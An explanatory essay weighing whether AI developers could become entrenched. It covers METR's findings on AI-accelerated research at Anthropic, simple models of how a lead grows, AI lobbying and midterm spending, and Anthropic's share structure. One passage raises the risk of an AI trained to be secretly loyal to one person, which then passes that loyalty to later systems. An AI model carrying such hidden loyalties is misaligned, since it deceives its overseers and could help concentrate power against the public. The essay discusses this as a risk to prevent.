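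A company that replaces most of its workers still depends on those who remain. Suppose it automates 980 of the 1,000 jobs at its data centers. The remaining 20 technicians can stop everything by walking out, and 20 people can agree on a plan more easily than 1,000 can. The company can afford to pay them very well, so they may not want to walk out, but they keep that power until the last essential job disappears. An AI developer also relies on people it doesn't employ, such as those who run chip factories and power stations.

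Nobody knows when AI might do all of these jobs. Hadshar cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every human task by 2047, and the same chance that it could do every occupation by 2116. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, and the gap makes both hard to trust. Many people in the industry expect full automation much sooner.

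AI systems might also refuse to help with a coup. Hadshar recommends that developers train them to reject such requests and to follow the law. But she worries that someone could train a system to be secretly loyal to one person, and that it might pass this loyalty on to later systems it helps build.

For now, employees can influence the people who run AI companies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to a group that opposes strict AI regulation and planned to give another $25 million in 2026. He backed out of the second donation after many OpenAI employees objected, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

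### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best evidence on Hadshar's second premise comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true pace were 1.3 or 3 times the old one, according to the long extracts in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

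METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's current acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of it, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Estimates of the new pace range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how the benchmarks are treated. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when the data include other developers' models, so the frontier as a whole may have sped up less than Anthropic did.

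Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect on their own work. Those who used its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. People often overestimate such gains, but 12 and 2 can both be right. Suppose that AI makes half of the work of building a model 12 times as fast, and leaves the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish, unchanged. Then

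total speed-up = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.85

Even infinitely fast AI would only double the pace in this example. Thomas Kwa similarly argues that if other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a fixed limit. Such limits are the main objection to runaway progress. METR looked for bottlenecks in computing, data and methods, and found no significant ones for the next 12 months. But its view changed several times as it got more information, and it isn't confident in the result.

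People still direct the research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this could soon change. The company also has a commercial reason to automate this work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads its stock market filing as a plan to have AI build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails.

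### When a lead grows and when it shrinks

Faster research gives a developer a lasting lead only if its rivals can't keep up. Let one unit be the progress a developer made in a year at the old pace. Suppose the leader now makes 2 units a year while a rival's own research produces 1. The rival also copies the leader, and so closes part of the gap between them, at a yearly rate c. Then

yearly growth of the gap = 2 − 1 − c × gap

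The gap stops growing at 1/c. If c is 4, which means copying removes about a third of the gap every month, the leader ends up only a quarter of a unit ahead. With no copying, the gap keeps growing by one unit a year. If the rival speeds up as much as the leader, its own research also produces 2 units, and copying gradually closes any existing gap.

Hadshar's concern is that a lead may feed on itself, since a developer with better AI also has better AI researchers. If each unit of lead adds k units to the leader's yearly progress,

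yearly growth of the gap = 1 + k × gap − c × gap

| Copying rate (c) | Final gap without feedback (k = 0) | Final gap with feedback (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | No limit |

The lead keeps growing only if the feedback is at least as strong as the copying. Nobody has measured either. Open-weight models have lagged only a short time behind public ones, which suggests that copying has been fast so far.

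Rivals may take longer to match the stronger models that leading developers keep unreleased, because they can't study and train on those models' answers as they can with a public model. Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express, and much of the acceleration is visible only in data that include its internal models. But a developer loses sales by keeping a model secret, and it needs revenue to pay for computing.

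Secrecy about methods slows copying too. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the details would risk showing others how to do the same. The redactions make METR's estimates hard to check. They also suggest that Anthropic thinks rivals could copy its methods if they knew them. If it is right, part of its lead would last only while those methods stay secret.

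Employees often take such secrets with them when they leave, and some start rivals. Many early American carmakers began this way, and so did Anthropic, whose founders had worked at OpenAI. If AI systems came to do most of the research, fewer people would know enough to start a rival. Automation would then both slow copying and strengthen the feedback, and together these make a lead keep growing.

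### Could money overwhelm the checks?

Hadshar describes several ways the checks on a powerful developer might fail. Someone might take control of military AI systems. AI advisers that people rely on might favor the companies that built them. Or a developer might become so rich that it could ignore or buy off governments. A company that started with 1 percent of world output and doubled its output every year, while everyone else's grew by 3 percent a year, would produce more than the rest of the world combined after seven years.

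No company could do this just by selling AI services, because its customers' incomes would limit its sales. It would also have to own factories, mines and land, which would give governments many opportunities to stop it. Hadshar also argues that most people who are powerful now would lose from extreme concentration, so they would resist it if they understood what was happening.

AI companies are spending more on politics. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. The companies' own filings total $5.79 million ($2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI), a difference that Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes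 to accounting methods. The quarter's spending was a record for each company by either count.

Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*), and Google regularly spends over $3 million a quarter (UA.News, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*). Anthropic spent about $1 on lobbying for every $8,000 of revenue, so it could spend far more if it thought lobbying worked.

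Much larger sums went into the midterm elections of November 2026, through super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited amounts on campaigns. The two main AI networks opposed each other. Anthropic and its chief executive helped fund Public First, which supports stricter regulation. Brockman and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen helped fund Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules. NDTV Profit gives these results:

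| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 | 41 |
| Race over Alex Bores, author of New York's AI law | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates had safe seats. Public First spent almost twice as much supporting Bores as its opponent spent trying to defeat him, but he still lost his primary. Leading the Future then spent more than $4.1 million on a Republican Senate candidate who lost in South Carolina, a heavily Republican state. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, spent more than $445 million on the elections, nearly four times as much as both networks combined. About half of it went to Republicans in Texas, who lost nearly all the statewide races (Miller,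 Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

Voters' hostility to AI limited what AI super PACs could achieve with their money. In an exit poll, two thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the super PACs changed tactics in response to this hostility. By late October, the two largest networks had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports.

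Public First spends money in support of regulation, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy nonprofit, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Opponents of regulation still have the easier task, because most federal laws need 60 votes in the Senate and 41 senators can block them. The companies also agree on some things. Both networks promote AI, and OpenAI has lobbied for antitrust protection so that competitors can share information, which might help them coordinate on safety but also limit competition.

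### What governments are doing

On September 29, 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta signed an accord at the White House. They promised internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. According to Infobae, President Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it.

A company's own account of its risks can be too reassuring. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and said the public report understated how fast research was accelerating. METR could find this only because Anthropic let it see private data.

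Governments can also demand information. The Federal Trade Commission sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents and privacy. According to POGO, members of Congress had introduced at least 99 AI bills by October, about half of them meant to reduce harms. But none of the major proposals to regulate frontier AI had become law by early December. Democrats won the House in November, and several promised to investigate technology companies.

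Antitrust lawsuits are slow. The cases against Google and Meta began in 2020 and are still on appeal. If AI research continues at the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, about twice the old rate, it would make about twelve years' worth of progress during six years of litigation. A court could still break up an AI company at the end of such a case, but the order might come too late to restore competition.

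Stronger government control also has dangers, as the East India Company's history suggests. Hadshar warns that more oversight of AI companies could make it easier for officials to seize power. Giving a ministry control over the best AI systems would take power from a company without making it less concentrated.

### Who controls Anthropic

If fewer employees can refuse orders, it matters more who can give them. Anthropic's filing to go public in October 2026 gives public investors very little say. The Class A shares they can buy together carry at most 49.9 percent of the vote, while a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share with the other 50.1 percent (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). According to the filing, Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

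Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so four people can decide most shareholder votes. If a majority of founders can't agree, the share follows the public's vote. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake, but they would keep control because the Class F share doesn't depend on how much stock they own. The share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

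Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, not its founders, elects and removes a majority of the directors. The trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. It can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes, but it could appoint directors who would. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so it restrains the founders only if the employees don't side with them.

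KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms once the founders' share disappears. A hostile buyer would then find it hard to replace the directors quickly.

Founder control itself is common. In 2025, 15 of the 31 American technology companies that went public had more than one class of shares. Anthropic's structure protects both safety decisions and bad decisions from investors who want higher profits. The structure's value depends heavily on the judgment of a few founders and trustees, and on whether the trustees would oppose the founders in a crisis.

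### How far to trust the historical record

Because of these differences, the historical evidence could understate the risk that leading AI companies become entrenched. Past leaders lost ground partly because employees left to start competitors, rivals copied their products, and courts had years to act. AI research that needs few people and moves quickly could weaken all three of these checks. No company in the record had a product that did the research for the next product largely on its own.

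But AI may weaken some of the advantages that kept earlier leaders in place. For example, AI that writes code makes it much cheaper for a bank to leave IBM's mainframes, and a challenger can use AI to copy a leader faster. Politicians have also reacted sooner than they did to the East India Company. AI had become an issue in American elections within four years of ChatGPT's release, while the East India Company's army was still growing half a century after the Battle of Plassey.

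These differences therefore mainly make history a less reliable guide to whether AI developers will become entrenched, rather than making entrenchment clearly more or less likely. The historical record is useful as long as developers resemble earlier companies in needing staff, customers and other companies' chips, but it would offer almost no guidance if AI removed those needs.

How much these new powers matter depends on the question. Suppose that, based on the historical record, a leading company has a 48 percent chance of keeping its place for 30 years, which follows from a half-life of 28 years. If there is also a 10 percent chance that AI makes the leader impossible to displace, the overall chance rises only to about 53 percent. The new powers therefore make little difference to an estimate of how long AI companies usually stay on top. But if the concern is a company that nobody could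 remove, nearly all of the risk comes from that 10 percent chance, which is a guess that data on past companies can't improve.
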